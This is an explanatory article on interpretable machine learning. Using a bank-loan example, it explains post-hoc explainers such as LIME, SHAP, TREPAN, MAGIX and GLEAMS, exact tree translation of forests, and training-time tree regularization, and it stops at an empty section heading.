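# Training-time methods for making black-box models globally interpretable

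## What does it mean to make a black-box model globally interpretable?

Machine-learning models inform decisions about credit, insurance and medical treatment. Many of the most accurate ones, especially deep neural networks, produce their outputs through thousands or even billions of small calculations that no person can follow. Interpretable machine learning is the study of how to describe what such models have learned in terms people can use.

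With most interpretability methods, a developer trains a network for accuracy alone and then runs a second program to explain it. A smaller family of methods changes the training itself, so that the finished network is easier to describe or comes with a description. These methods aim for a global description, which covers the model's behaviour over all its inputs and not just the reasons for a single output.

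### A loan model with three inputs

Suppose a bank trains a neural network on its past loans. The network takes three inputs (yearly income, debt as a percentage of income, and years in the current job) and returns a score between 0 and 1, the estimated chance that the applicant will repay. The bank lends if the score is 0.5 or higher. Even with so few inputs, a network with two hidden layers of 64 units has 4,481 weights and biases, and nobody can work out the lending policy by reading them. The network is a *black-box model*, meaning that its computation is too large or complex for a person to follow. Large ensembles of decision trees are black boxes too.

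*A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) remarks that people probably don't ask for a detailed explanation when a bank approves their loan, but want reasons when it refuses. A refused applicant needs a *local explanation*, a description of how the model behaves at or near her own input. The bank's auditor needs a *global explanation*, a description of the policy the model applies to everyone. A collection of local explanations does not amount to a global one. For example, the model might refuse anyone with heavy debt regardless of income, so income would make no difference to a heavily indebted applicant but could decide the outcome for another. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) makes the general point that features that matter globally may not matter near a given input, and vice versa.

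A global explanation of the loan network could be a small decision tree that refuses anyone whose debt exceeds 40% of income, approves anyone else who earns over 30,000, and approves the rest only if they have been in their job for at least five years. If the bank fits this tree to the outputs of the finished network, the tree is a *surrogate*, a simple model that imitates a black-box model. Fitting a surrogate is a *post-hoc method*, which explains the network after training and leaves it unchanged. A *training-time method* instead changes the loss, layers or data during training so that the network becomes easier to explain.

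One measure of how well the tree explains the network is *fidelity*, or how closely the surrogate's outputs match the model's. If the tree and network reach the same decision on 940 of 1,000 applicants, fidelity is 94%, and the tree misrepresents the network's decision on the other 60. Fidelity doesn't measure how well either one predicts who actually repaid, so a tree can have perfect fidelity to an inaccurate network.

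*Faithfulness* further requires the explanation to name what the model's outputs actually depend on. Suppose that, in the bank's records, income rises with years in the job, and that the network uses income but ignores job tenure. A tree that tests tenure instead of income could match the network on almost every past applicant and still name the wrong input. The error would show up when someone well paid but new to their job applied. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation, which they think may be the worst case of all. Researchers still have no direct test of faithfulness. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models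 with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls it an open validation problem, because the available proxies rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

The last criterion is *simulability*, which means that a person can work through the explanation by hand and arrive at the model's prediction. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, asks that a person be able to step through every calculation in "reasonable time". The three-question tree easily meets this criterion. No type of model is guaranteed to meet it, however, because simulability also depends on size. Lipton points out that a deep tree or a linear model with very many inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable models, limits the depth of its standard decision trees for this reason. Some popular explanations also fail the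 criterion. For example, the applicant can see which inputs matter from a list of important inputs ("debt first, then income"), but she cannot compute a decision from it.

### What LIME and SHAP compute

The two best-known explainers are both local and post-hoc. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model around one input. Take an applicant who earns 28,000, owes 45% of her income and has held her job for nine years; the network scores her at 0.30. LIME generates thousands of made-up applicants by varying her details, runs the network on each, gives more weight to those who resemble her, and fits a short linear formula to the resulting scores. In symbols, it picks the explanation $g$ that minimises

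$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g),$$

where $f$ is the network, $\pi_x$ is the weight for closeness to the applicant $x$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the weighted error of $g$ as an imitation of $f$, and $\Omega$ measures how complicated $g$ is. The coefficients of the formula are the explanation: so much off the score for each extra point of debt, so much on for each extra year in the job. For text or images, LIME makes its variations by deleting words or greying out patches. The formula holds only near this applicant. The next one sits in a different neighbourhood and needs a fresh sample with a fresh fit.

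SHAP answers a slightly different question: how did this applicant's score come to differ from the average score? Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed the answer from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a group's winnings among its members. Let $v(S)$ be the network's average score among applicants who match this one on the inputs in the set $S$. For her, the eight averages might be:

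| Inputs on which applicants match her | Average score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.60 |
| income | 0.50 |
| debt | 0.40 |
| years in job | 0.66 |
| income and debt | 0.22 |
| income and years in job | 0.58 |
| debt and years in job | 0.46 |
| all three | 0.30 |

The contribution of input $i$ is its average effect over all the orders in which one could bring the inputs in:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

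where $F$ is the full set of inputs and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. Bringing in debt first lowers the average from 0.60 to 0.40. After income, debt lowers it from 0.50 to 0.22; after years in the job, from 0.66 to 0.46; and last of all, from 0.58 to 0.30. With weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, debt contributes −0.24. The same sum gives −0.13 for income and +0.07 for years in the job. The three add up to −0.30, which is exactly the distance from the average score of 0.60 to her 0.30.

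The number of combinations doubles with each input, from eight with three inputs to more than a million with twenty, so Lundberg and Lee offer approximations. Kernel SHAP estimates all the contributions together with a weighted linear regression and can work from a sample of the combinations. Faster versions use the structure of particular kinds of model, and for a linear model with independent inputs the contributions follow directly from the coefficients. For a general network, the calculation has to be repeated for every applicant, because the averages in the table apply only to the applicant they were computed for.

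### Two meanings of "model-agnostic"

Both LIME and Kernel SHAP carry the label "model-agnostic", and so do several training-time methods, which use the word for something else.

In the older and more common sense, an explainer is model-agnostic if it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, defend this approach because it is flexible. Developers can use whatever model is most accurate, swap it for a newer one, and keep the same form of explanation. Such a *query-only explainer* would work on a loan model that the bank rents from another company and cannot inspect. Ribeiro et al. concede that this approach may not provide a global understanding of a very complex model, since a global explanation tends to be either unreadable or too crude.

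The other sense of "model-agnostic" applies to training methods. In *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019) call their method, ExpO, model-agnostic because the term it adds to the loss works with any differentiable model, meaning one that gradient descent can train. Such a method is *architecture-agnostic*. LIME can explain both the rented model and an ordinary random forest, but an architecture-agnostic method cannot be used on the rented model, because it requires control over training, or on the random forest, which has no gradients to follow.

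The ambiguity causes confusion. Burkart and Huber state that there is no model-agnostic way to learn interpretable models. That is true of models that people read directly, such as trees or linear formulas, since choosing one means choosing a model class. An architecture-agnostic penalty avoids this restriction because it has a weaker goal, which is to make the network's behaviour simpler to describe while the network itself remains a black box.

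### What an explanation costs

Papers on training-time methods often claim that their explanations require no extra work at prediction time. This claim is easier to judge if we separate the extra work during training, the work done once after training, and the work repeated for each prediction explained.

All of LIME's computation falls in the last of these, because it explains each prediction separately. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro et al., 2016) reports that explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 trees took under 3 seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 samples, while explaining one prediction of Inception, an image-recognition network, took around 10 minutes. At those speeds, explaining the forest's predictions for 10,000 loan applicants would take about eight hours, and explaining Inception's predictions for 10,000 images would take more than two months. Hardware has improved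 a great deal since 2016, but the total computation still grows with every prediction explained.

| Way of explaining | Added training cost | One-off cost after training | Cost per prediction explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME or Kernel SHAP | none | none | many runs of the model |
| Surrogate tree fitted after training | none | one batch of model outputs and one tree fit | none |
| Network penalised towards a small tree | computing the penalty | at most one more tree fit | none |
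| ExpO, then LIME | computing the penalty | none | many runs of the model |
| Feature gates | a few extra weights | reading the weights | none |

A surrogate tree fitted once to a finished network (the second row) also requires no extra computation to explain each prediction. A loan officer can read the explanation off the branch without running the network again. Training-time methods therefore save computation mainly over explainers that work prediction by prediction. They have little of this advantage over an ordinary post-hoc surrogate, and may well require more computation overall.

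*ScoresActivation* (Covaci, Galiș and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how training-time methods are usually compared with post-hoc ones. It adds feature gates to a network, which are learned weights that multiply the input features and later serve as a ranking of their importance. The paper describes this ranking as essentially "for free"; it adds 2–5% to training time. The paper compares it with SHAP, run on 100 test inputs and averaged into a single ranking, which it times at 300 seconds in one place and roughly 12 seconds in another. Whichever figure is right, a bank that wanted one overall ranking would spend that time only once per model.

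ExpO doesn't reduce the work at prediction time, because LIME or a similar explainer still has to run on each input, and it makes training slower. For a model with $d$ inputs, the penalty needs at least $d$ extra sample points around each training example and a linear fit whose computation grows with $d^3$, though Plumb and colleagues also give a faster version that varies one randomly chosen input at a time. In return, ExpO makes the explanations better. On their regression datasets, the fidelity and stability measures improved by at least around 25%, and often by more than half, with accuracy about the same or slightly better.

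Unlike post-hoc methods, training-time methods are meant to produce a model that is easier to explain truthfully. If a post-hoc tree disagrees with the loan network on a fifth of applicants, the bank can accept the errors or grow a bigger tree that fewer people can follow. With a training-time method, it can instead change the network until a small tree fits it. In the terms of *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019), post-hoc methods can improve only descriptive accuracy (how well an explanation captures what the model has learned), whereas methods that shape the model also affect its predictive accuracy, and may lower it. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it, and that such models must face the same faithfulness tests as post-hoc explanations.

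### The penalised objective

Many of these methods share one recipe. Ordinary training looks for network weights $\theta$ that make the prediction error small. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, whose method pushes a network towards behaviour that a small tree can reproduce, write the modified goal as

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\ \sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(y_n,\hat y_n)\;+\;\lambda\,\Psi(\theta).$$

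The first term is the task loss, which for the bank measures how far the predicted chance of repayment $\hat y_n$ is from borrower $n$'s actual outcome $y_n$. The second is the interpretability penalty $\Psi$, which is large when the network's behaviour is hard to describe. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the task loss. With $\lambda=0$ the bank gets the ordinary network, while a very large $\lambda$ may produce a network that gives every applicant the same score, which is easy to explain but useless. ExpO's objective has the same form, with a penalty for behaviour that a linear formula fails to match near each training example.

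LIME's objective also adds an error to a complexity term, but LIME searches over explanations of a fixed network, whereas here the search is over networks. Training by gradient descent therefore requires a penalty $\Psi$ whose gradient with respect to the weights can be computed, but many natural measures of simplicity, such as the size of a tree, change in jumps.

Wu and colleagues motivate such a search by observing that deep networks often have many optima of similar accuracy, among which one "might hope" to find some that are easier to interpret. Statisticians call this abundance the Rashomon effect, a name Leo Breiman took from Kurosawa's film about conflicting accounts of the same crimes. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines the Rashomon set as all the models in a class whose training loss is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest loss in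 that class.

There is good evidence that the set is large for neural networks. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their random choices, such as the starting weights. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, accuracy averaged about 93% with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 points. On spoken-letter data, the standard deviation was up to 1.8 points. Post-hoc attribution methods suggested that networks of similar accuracy could rely on different features even when they gave the same answer, though Apicella and colleagues do not treat this as proof that the networks work differently inside. The training did not encourage simplicity, so the experiment leaves open whether any of the networks was simple.

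In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that when there are many good models, some of them are probably simple. If the good models fill a large enough region of the space of functions, and simple functions can closely approximate complicated ones, that region probably contains a simple function. Semenova and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this in all 52 datasets they examined. As they allowed deeper trees or higher-degree polynomials, the best training error fell at first and then levelled off.

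Rudin ties the argument to noise in the data. Of two loan applicants with identical incomes, debts and job histories, one may repay and the other default, and no model of those three inputs can tell them apart. This noise leaves many models about equally good, which makes the loan network a favourable case for the argument. Rudin expects the effect to be weaker on vision and language problems, where there is less noise (a photograph of a chair always shows a chair), and expects very complex networks to keep their lead there. Even where a simple and accurate function exists, gradient descent on a penalised loss may not find it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that in many domains there may be no network that is both accurate and close to a single small tree, in which case any strong penalty would greatly increase the error.

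## How well can a model be explained as a whole after training?

Changing how a network trains is worthwhile only if explaining the finished network doesn't work well enough. The fairest comparison is with explainers that only query the model, because the people who want an explanation often have no other access. A regulator examining the bank's loan model, for instance, may never see its weights. Puri, Gupta and colleagues (2017) built *MAGIX* partly for marketers who pay for a personalisation platform and want to know how it selects content for each visitor.

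A query-only explainer still works if the model is replaced, and it lets a bank compare a neural network with a random forest by fitting the same kind of tree to both. The explanation can also use different inputs from the model's. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (Islam, Eberle and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a text classifier that computes with numerical word vectors but is explained using actual words.

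### Surrogate trees

Craven and Shavlik introduced the surrogate tree with an algorithm called TREPAN, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996). An ordinary tree-learning algorithm chooses each test using the training examples that reach that point in the tree, so tests in the lower branches are based on few examples. TREPAN generates more inputs and labels them with the network's predictions. For example, if a branch covers applicants with debt below 40% of income and earnings under 30,000, and only 50 past applicants fit, TREPAN generates more applicants who meet both conditions until it has at least 1,000 to use in choosing the next test. It draws each value from that feature's distribution in the training data.

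The algorithm always expands the node $n$ with the highest value of

$$f(n)=\text{reach}(n)\times\bigl(1-\text{fidelity}(n)\bigr),$$

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node. A node that 30% of applicants reach, with 80% fidelity, scores 0.06 and comes before a node with 5% reach and 50% fidelity, which scores 0.025. A test may combine several conditions, as in "at least two of these three hold". A branch ends when the network almost certainly gives nearly all inputs there the same class, and the whole tree stops growing at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 tests.

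TREPAN was tested on networks with at most one hidden layer of 40 units, and the results were compared with those of C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the data.

| Dataset | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
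| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

On all four datasets, the tree that imitated the network was more accurate than the tree that C4.5 learned from the data, and it had fewer tests. Its fidelity to the network was less reassuring. On the promoter data, it disagreed with the network on roughly one DNA sequence in seven, even though the networks were tiny by present standards. Craven and Shavlik warned that some networks might need very large trees.

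TREPAN draws each feature separately, so it produces unusual combinations, such as well-paid applicants who are new to their jobs. These combinations can show whether the network relies on income or on tenure, which the bank's own records may not reveal. But the tree may use some of its few tests on people who would never apply.

### Sets of rules

Puri and colleagues object that every path through a tree starts with the same test, so every rule read from the tree mentions that feature, whether or not it helps. Their method, MAGIX, produces independent rules instead. It first divides numerical features into ranges. It then runs LIME on one training example after another and collects the conditions that matter locally, such as "debt between 40% and 60%", until these conditions cover the training set.

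A genetic algorithm combines the conditions into rules. Each candidate rule is a string of bits, one per condition, so 1001 means "if conditions 1 and 4 hold, predict refusal". For each class, a population of 1,200 candidates goes through 600 generations of recombination and random change, with the fitness function

$$F(R)=\text{RMI}(R)-\frac{\text{number of conditions in }R}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of conditions available. RMI is the mutual information between the rule's applying and the model's predicting that class, with a minus sign if the rule points the wrong way. It favours rules that are both precise and broad, while the other term favours short ones. MAGIX finally discards redundant rules and those that fail on held-out data.

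For a forest of 400 trees that rated cars, one rule was that low safety means "unacceptable". The forest rated every low-safety car unacceptable, and these cars made up 49% of all those it rated unacceptable. On test data, a single rule reproduced 25% of the forest's ratings, five rules reproduced 86%, and ten reproduced 90%. Twenty rules reproduced 89%, because some of the added rules misclassified cars. On the marketing platform, one published rule had a precision of only 51%, so the platform made a different choice for almost half of the visitors the rule described.

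*Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) introduces BETA, which arranges its rules on two levels. An outer condition picks out a group, such as applicants with under five years in their job, and inner rules describe the model's predictions for that group. BETA chooses rules from a large pool of candidates to maximise a weighted score for agreement with the model, coverage, brevity and lack of overlap, with caps on the number and length of the rules. Finding the best set is NP-hard (no known method does this efficiently in every case), so BETA uses a local search that guarantees at least about a fifth of the best possible score.

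On health records from about 33,000 people, BETA agreed with a five-layer network's diagnoses of depression about 85% of the time using five groups. LIME needed about 20 neighbourhoods to do as well. But at that level of agreement, BETA's rules averaged ten conditions, which is a lot to read. In a study, 33 participants answered questions about BETA's rules correctly 94.5% of the time, against 89.2% and 83.7% for two other rule formats, and they were faster. The questions tested whether people could work out what followed from the rules on the screen, so a participant could get full marks even if the rules misdescribed the network.

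### A linear formula for each region

A tree or rule set gives the same answer for every input in a region, which suits models that output decisions better than models that output scores. GLEAMS (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024) instead fits a linear formula in each region. It spreads sample points evenly over the full range of every feature, queries the model at each point and divides the feature space into rectangular regions. It keeps splitting each region until a linear formula explains at least 95% of the variance in the model's outputs there, or until too few points remain.

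Anyone who wants to explain a particular loan score can then find the applicant's cell and read off the coefficients, with no further queries. The importance of feature $j$ over the whole model is

$$I_j=\frac{1}{V(\mathcal X)}\sum_R V(R)\,\bigl|\hat\beta_j^R\bigr|,$$

where $V(R)$ is the volume of cell $R$, $V(\mathcal X)$ is the volume of the whole input space and $\hat\beta_j^R$ is the feature's coefficient in that cell. If debt has a coefficient of −1.2 in 60% of the space and +0.3 in the rest, its importance is 0.84. The weights are volumes and not numbers of applicants, so a large cell where nobody applies counts for more than a small, crowded one.

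Building the GLEAMS surrogate took about five minutes per dataset. Visani and colleagues scored explanations by the rank correlation (maximum 1) between the importance given to each feature and an expected loss computed for that feature. On wine data with a boosted-tree model, GLEAMS scored 0.36 over the whole input space, ahead of SHAP at 0.27 and LIME at 0.24. On house prices with a neural network, GLEAMS scored 0.24, well below SHAP at 0.81. Visani and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of features in the house-price data, which makes the model's surface harder to cover with a given number of points. GLEAMS also requires all features to be continuous.

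### Rankings of the inputs

The shortest global explanation is a list of features in order of importance. The usual way to produce one is to compute SHAP values for a sample of $m$ inputs and average their sizes:

$$I_j=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}|\varphi_{ij}|,$$

where $\varphi_{ij}$ is feature $j$'s contribution to the score of input $i$. If debt takes 0.24 off one applicant's score and adds 0.20 to another's, its mean absolute SHAP value is 0.22. The sign disappears, and in some cases no single sign would be right. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, prove this with the function

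$$f(x_1,x_2)=a\,\bigl(x_1^2-\mathbb E[x_1^2]\bigr)+c\,x_2,$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and $x_1$ is distributed symmetrically around zero. With a large enough $a$, $x_1$ tops the ranking. But the output rises as $x_1$ moves away from zero in either direction, so the coefficient of $x_1$ in the best linear summary is exactly zero. Puri and colleagues describe a loan model of this shape, in which the risk of rejection falls between the ages of 20 and 25 and rises between 60 and 65.

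SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) introduced in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, applies Shapley values to the model's accuracy and not to its scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, writes the value of a set of inputs $S$ as

$$v(S)=-\mathbb E\bigl[\ell\bigl(f(X_S,X'_{\bar S}),Y\bigr)\bigr]+\text{const},$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $Y$ is the true outcome and $X'_{\bar S}$ stands for random values that replace the hidden inputs. The resulting importances add up to the model's total predictive power. Permutation importance is simpler. It shuffles one column of the data, so that each applicant gets someone else's debt, and records how much the model's error grows.

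These measures can disagree about the same network. In the network that uses income and ignores job tenure, shuffling tenure changes none of the scores, so its permutation importance is zero. SAGE, as originally defined, fills in a hidden income with values typical of applicants with the same tenure. Knowing the tenure therefore improves the guess at income, so SAGE assigns tenure some importance. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) identifies this as a flaw of SAGE and adds that sampling these typical values takes a lot of computation. A bank also shouldn't use the scores to decide which inputs to drop, since *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites counterexamples in which Shapley scores are a poor guide to selecting features.

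Every cost in the following table arises once per model.

| Explainer | What it produces | Data it needs besides the model's answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAN | a small tree | training inputs | at least 1,000 classified inputs per test |
| MAGIX | separate if-then rules | training inputs | many LIME runs and a genetic search for each class |
| BETA | rules grouped by subpopulation | a set of inputs | a search over candidate rules |
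| GLEAMS | a tree with linear formulas | the range of each feature | one batch of queries and one fit |
| Mean absolute SHAP | a ranking | a set of inputs | one SHAP calculation per sampled input |
| SAGE | shares of predictive power | inputs with true outcomes | model runs on many subsets of features |
| Permutation importance | the error each feature prevents | inputs with true outcomes | at least one pass over the data per feature |

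The need for true outcomes is a real obstacle in lending, because nobody knows whether the applicants whom the bank refused would have repaid.

### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

*Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) analyses surrogates by how complex they are, how faithfully they imitate the model, and how much of the input space they cover. Improving one of these usually worsens another. In the paper's two-feature example, a tree of depth 5 with seven leaves matched the black box on 92% of a grid of points that spanned the data. For a smaller region, a tree of the same size could match the black box more closely, or a smaller tree could reach 92%.

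Poyiadzi and colleagues also fitted linear classifiers to a neural network's predictions inside circles of various sizes around one input. The first feature's coefficient was positive in the widest circle but negative in narrower ones, where the fit was better. Each classifier summarised only its own circle, so a correctly fitted global summary can still get the direction of an effect wrong for a particular person. When they repeated the fit 500 times at each radius, average fidelity generally fell as the circle grew.

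The explainers above handle the trade-off differently. The MAGIX rule about unsafe cars is simple and perfectly precise, but it covers less than half of the forest's rejections. GLEAMS covers everything and is designed for high fidelity in every cell, so it needs many cells to approximate a complicated model. TREPAN also covers everything, but it limits complexity by allowing only 15 tests, which lowers its fidelity. An auditor of the bank's whole policy can't reduce coverage, so they must accept either a long description or an inaccurate one.

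### Exact translation

A forest of decision trees always has a perfect surrogate. Its answer changes only where an input crosses a threshold in one of its trees, so a single tree that tests enough of those thresholds can reproduce every answer. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) gives an algorithm that finds the smallest such tree.

Finding a single tree equivalent to a forest is hard, and so is checking a proposed one. Two trees are easy to compare. Each leaf is a box in the input space, and the trees are equivalent if overlapping boxes always have the same label, so a program can check every pair of leaves. Vidal and Ferry (2026) note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that this takes polynomial time. A forest is harder to compare because its trees vote, and their combined thresholds cut the input space into a grid.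 With 17 features and nine thresholds on each, the grid has $10^{17}$ cells. Vidal and colleagues proved that deciding whether one tree agrees with an ensemble everywhere is NP-hard.

Exact translation can still be manageable in practice. Vidal and colleagues converted forests of ten trees, each with at most eight leaves, into equivalent single trees on six datasets. A faster version of their algorithm, which guarantees an exact match but not the smallest tree, took under a minute on data with 50 features and over 130,000 examples. The size of the single trees was a bigger problem than the running time. The forests had 51 leaves in total on average, while the single trees averaged 567 when the algorithm minimised depth and 227 when it minimised leaves. On the breast-cancer data, the forest had 61 leaves and the exact tree had at least 890.

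Most of those leaves covered regions with no training data. When Vidal and colleagues removed every test that had no training examples on one side, the average fell from 567 leaves to 33, fewer than in the forest. Accuracy fell only from 80.4% to 80.3%. The pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to match the forest, and on the breast-cancer data its accuracy dropped from 95.3% to 94.6%, so its predictions must have differed from the forest's for some new patients. As a compromise, Vidal and Ferry describe requiring an exact match only for plausible inputs.

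An explainer that can only query the model cannot do any of this. The algorithm reads the thresholds inside the forest, and no finite number of queries can prove that two functions of continuous inputs agree everywhere. Vidal and colleagues consider exact agreement typically unachievable for neural networks.

### Many trees for one model

A model can have more than one perfect surrogate. The loan tree from the previous section first refuses anyone with debt above 40% of income, then looks at income, then at job tenure. Another tree could make the same decision about every possible applicant by starting with income, testing debt on both branches, and testing tenure only for low earners with acceptable debt. Islam and colleagues observe that features near the top of a tree usually matter more, but a reader who relied on this would rank debt first after reading one tree and income first after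 reading the other. The trees that reproduced the forests exactly also varied. On diabetes data, those with the least depth averaged 9.6 levels and 460 leaves, while those with the fewest leaves averaged 15 levels and 170 leaves for the same forests.

Approximate surrogates can differ more in this way, since a small tree that tests tenure may have about the same fidelity as one that tests income. Some of this variation is only sampling noise. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) presents a method that actively chooses its queries, and a theorem suggesting that the extracted trees become more alike as the number of queries grows. But more queries wouldn't help a reader choose between two trees that compute the same function.

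The main argument against explaining a network only after training is that ordinary training rewards only correct predictions, so the network need not end up simple. If its behaviour is complicated, any summary short enough to read has to leave much of it out, and which parts it leaves out depends partly on the explainer. *Concept Tree* (2019) describes the usual arrangement, in which the black box makes the decisions in production and the surrogate supplies the explanations. Wherever the two disagree, an applicant gets reasons for a decision that the model didn't make. Some researchers conclude that one should discard the black box altogether.

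The evidence supports a weaker version of the argument. TREPAN's small trees matched small networks on 86–96% of test cases, and the pruned trees of Vidal and colleagues were compact, so an unconstrained model can be fairly simple on the inputs that occur in practice. But nothing in ordinary training makes this likely for the next model, and the developer finds out whether it is simple only after training. An explanation with high fidelity on test data can also still contain errors that matter.

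### What a rough summary is good for

An imperfect surrogate tree can still help an audit, because the auditor can check its findings. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) extracts trees from language models based on BERT, a text-processing network, to look for gender bias. Its algorithm, TREPAC, builds the trees from the models' answers to queries. It estimates how many queries and how large a tree it needs using the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, which relates the number of examples to the error to expect.

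Suppose an auditor extracts a tree from a lender's model and finds a test on the applicant's sex near the top. She can then submit pairs of applications that differ only in that field and see whether the model's answers differ. This check uses the model itself, so it doesn't matter that the tree is wrong about some applicants. Puri and colleagues suggest a similar use for their rules. An expert who spots an implausible rule can trace it to a quirk of the training data, and the developers can retrain the model on more varied examples.

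A tree with no such test is much weaker evidence. If it matches the loan network on 940 of 1,000 applicants, the other 60 could include everyone who started a new job in the past six months. The tree would not show this, and the auditor would have to already suspect a problem with that group to test for it.

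## Can a neural network be trained to behave like a small decision tree?

A surrogate tree fitted after training can be both small and accurate only if the network happens to behave simply. *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) proposed *tree regularization* to make this more likely. The method repeatedly fits a decision tree to the network's predictions during training and adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the length of the tree's branches, so gradient descent favours networks that a short tree can imitate. The finished network still makes all the predictions, but it comes with a tree that describes it.

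### Average path length

The penalty stands for the work a person would have to do to reach the network's answers by hand. To compute it, a program runs the current network on a set of training inputs, rounds each output to yes or no, and fits an ordinary decision tree to those answers. The true outcomes play no part in this step, because the tree has to describe the network, mistakes included. The program then counts the tests that each input meets on its way down the tree and takes the mean:

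$$\Omega(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\text{pathlength}(T_\theta,x_n),$$

where $T_\theta$ is the tree fitted to the network with weights $\theta$, and $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the inputs. This is the *average path length*.

The loan tree refuses anyone with too much debt after one test, approves good earners after two, and decides the rest by job tenure after three. If 50%, 30% and 20% of applicants stop at these points, the average path length is

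$$0.5\times1+0.3\times2+0.2\times3=1.7.$$

If the network had a more complicated policy for low earners, so that the tree needed a fourth test for 10% of applicants, the average number of tests would rise to 1.8. Wu and colleagues keep the settings that control the tree's accuracy fixed, so a complicated network produces a long tree rather than one that fits badly.

They penalised the tree's average path length rather than its number of nodes. A node count would heavily penalise a tree that has many nodes because of a few unusual cases, even if it gives most people an answer after two tests. When they tried the node count on four public datasets, it did worse than average path length. As they strengthened the node-count penalty, networks tended to jump from complex and accurate to trivial, with little in between.

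### A penalty without a gradient

Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how the penalty changes when that weight changes slightly. A tiny change to one weight of the loan network usually alters nobody's decision, so the program fits the same tree, the average path length stays the same, and the slope is zero. Occasionally the change flips an applicant's decision, the tree gains or loses a test, and the average jumps. Because the penalty is flat except at these jumps, gradient descent cannot use it to adjust the weights.

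Wu and colleagues get around this with a second network, which learns to predict the average path length from the weights of the first. Its input is the full list of weights $\theta$ and its output is a single number, $\hat\Omega(\theta)$. They call it a surrogate, but it imitates the penalty and not the model, so *estimator* is a less confusing name. It learns from pairs of weight vectors and their true average path lengths by minimising

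$$\sum_{j=1}^{J}\bigl(\Omega(\theta_j)-\hat\Omega(\theta_j;\xi)\bigr)^2+\epsilon\lVert\xi\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\xi$ stands for the estimator's own weights and the last term keeps them small. Since the estimator is differentiable, backpropagation can work out how each weight of the loan network affects the estimated path length. Training then goes round a loop:

1. Update the main network by gradient descent on the task loss plus $\lambda\hat\Omega(\theta)$, and save its weights after each step.
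2. For each saved set of weights, fit a tree to the predictions those weights produce, and record the true average path length.
3. Retrain the estimator on these pairs, and return to step 1.

Early in training there are too few pairs, so Wu and colleagues add randomly generated weight vectors and compute the true path length for each. They also train copies of the main network from different starting weights, without the penalty, and collect the weights those copies pass through (random restarts). Later, old pairs go out of date because the main network has moved away from its early weights, so they use a moving window that keeps only the pairs from recent epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data).

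The estimator had a single hidden layer of 25 units in most of these experiments. With 100 units it overfitted, predicting path lengths extremely well for a few iterations and then much worse. The estimator takes the main network's weights as input, and the largest speech network had 23,100 of them, so even a fully connected layer of 25 units has 577,500 weights. Yet Wu and colleagues trained the estimator on about 100 pairs at a time. Presumably this can work because the estimator only has to be roughly right near the main network's current weights.

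They also tried methods that don't need an estimator, such as perturbing the inputs to estimate a gradient or using a gradient-free search algorithm. These either required far too much computation or got stuck in solutions that depended on the starting point.

### Accuracy at equal path length

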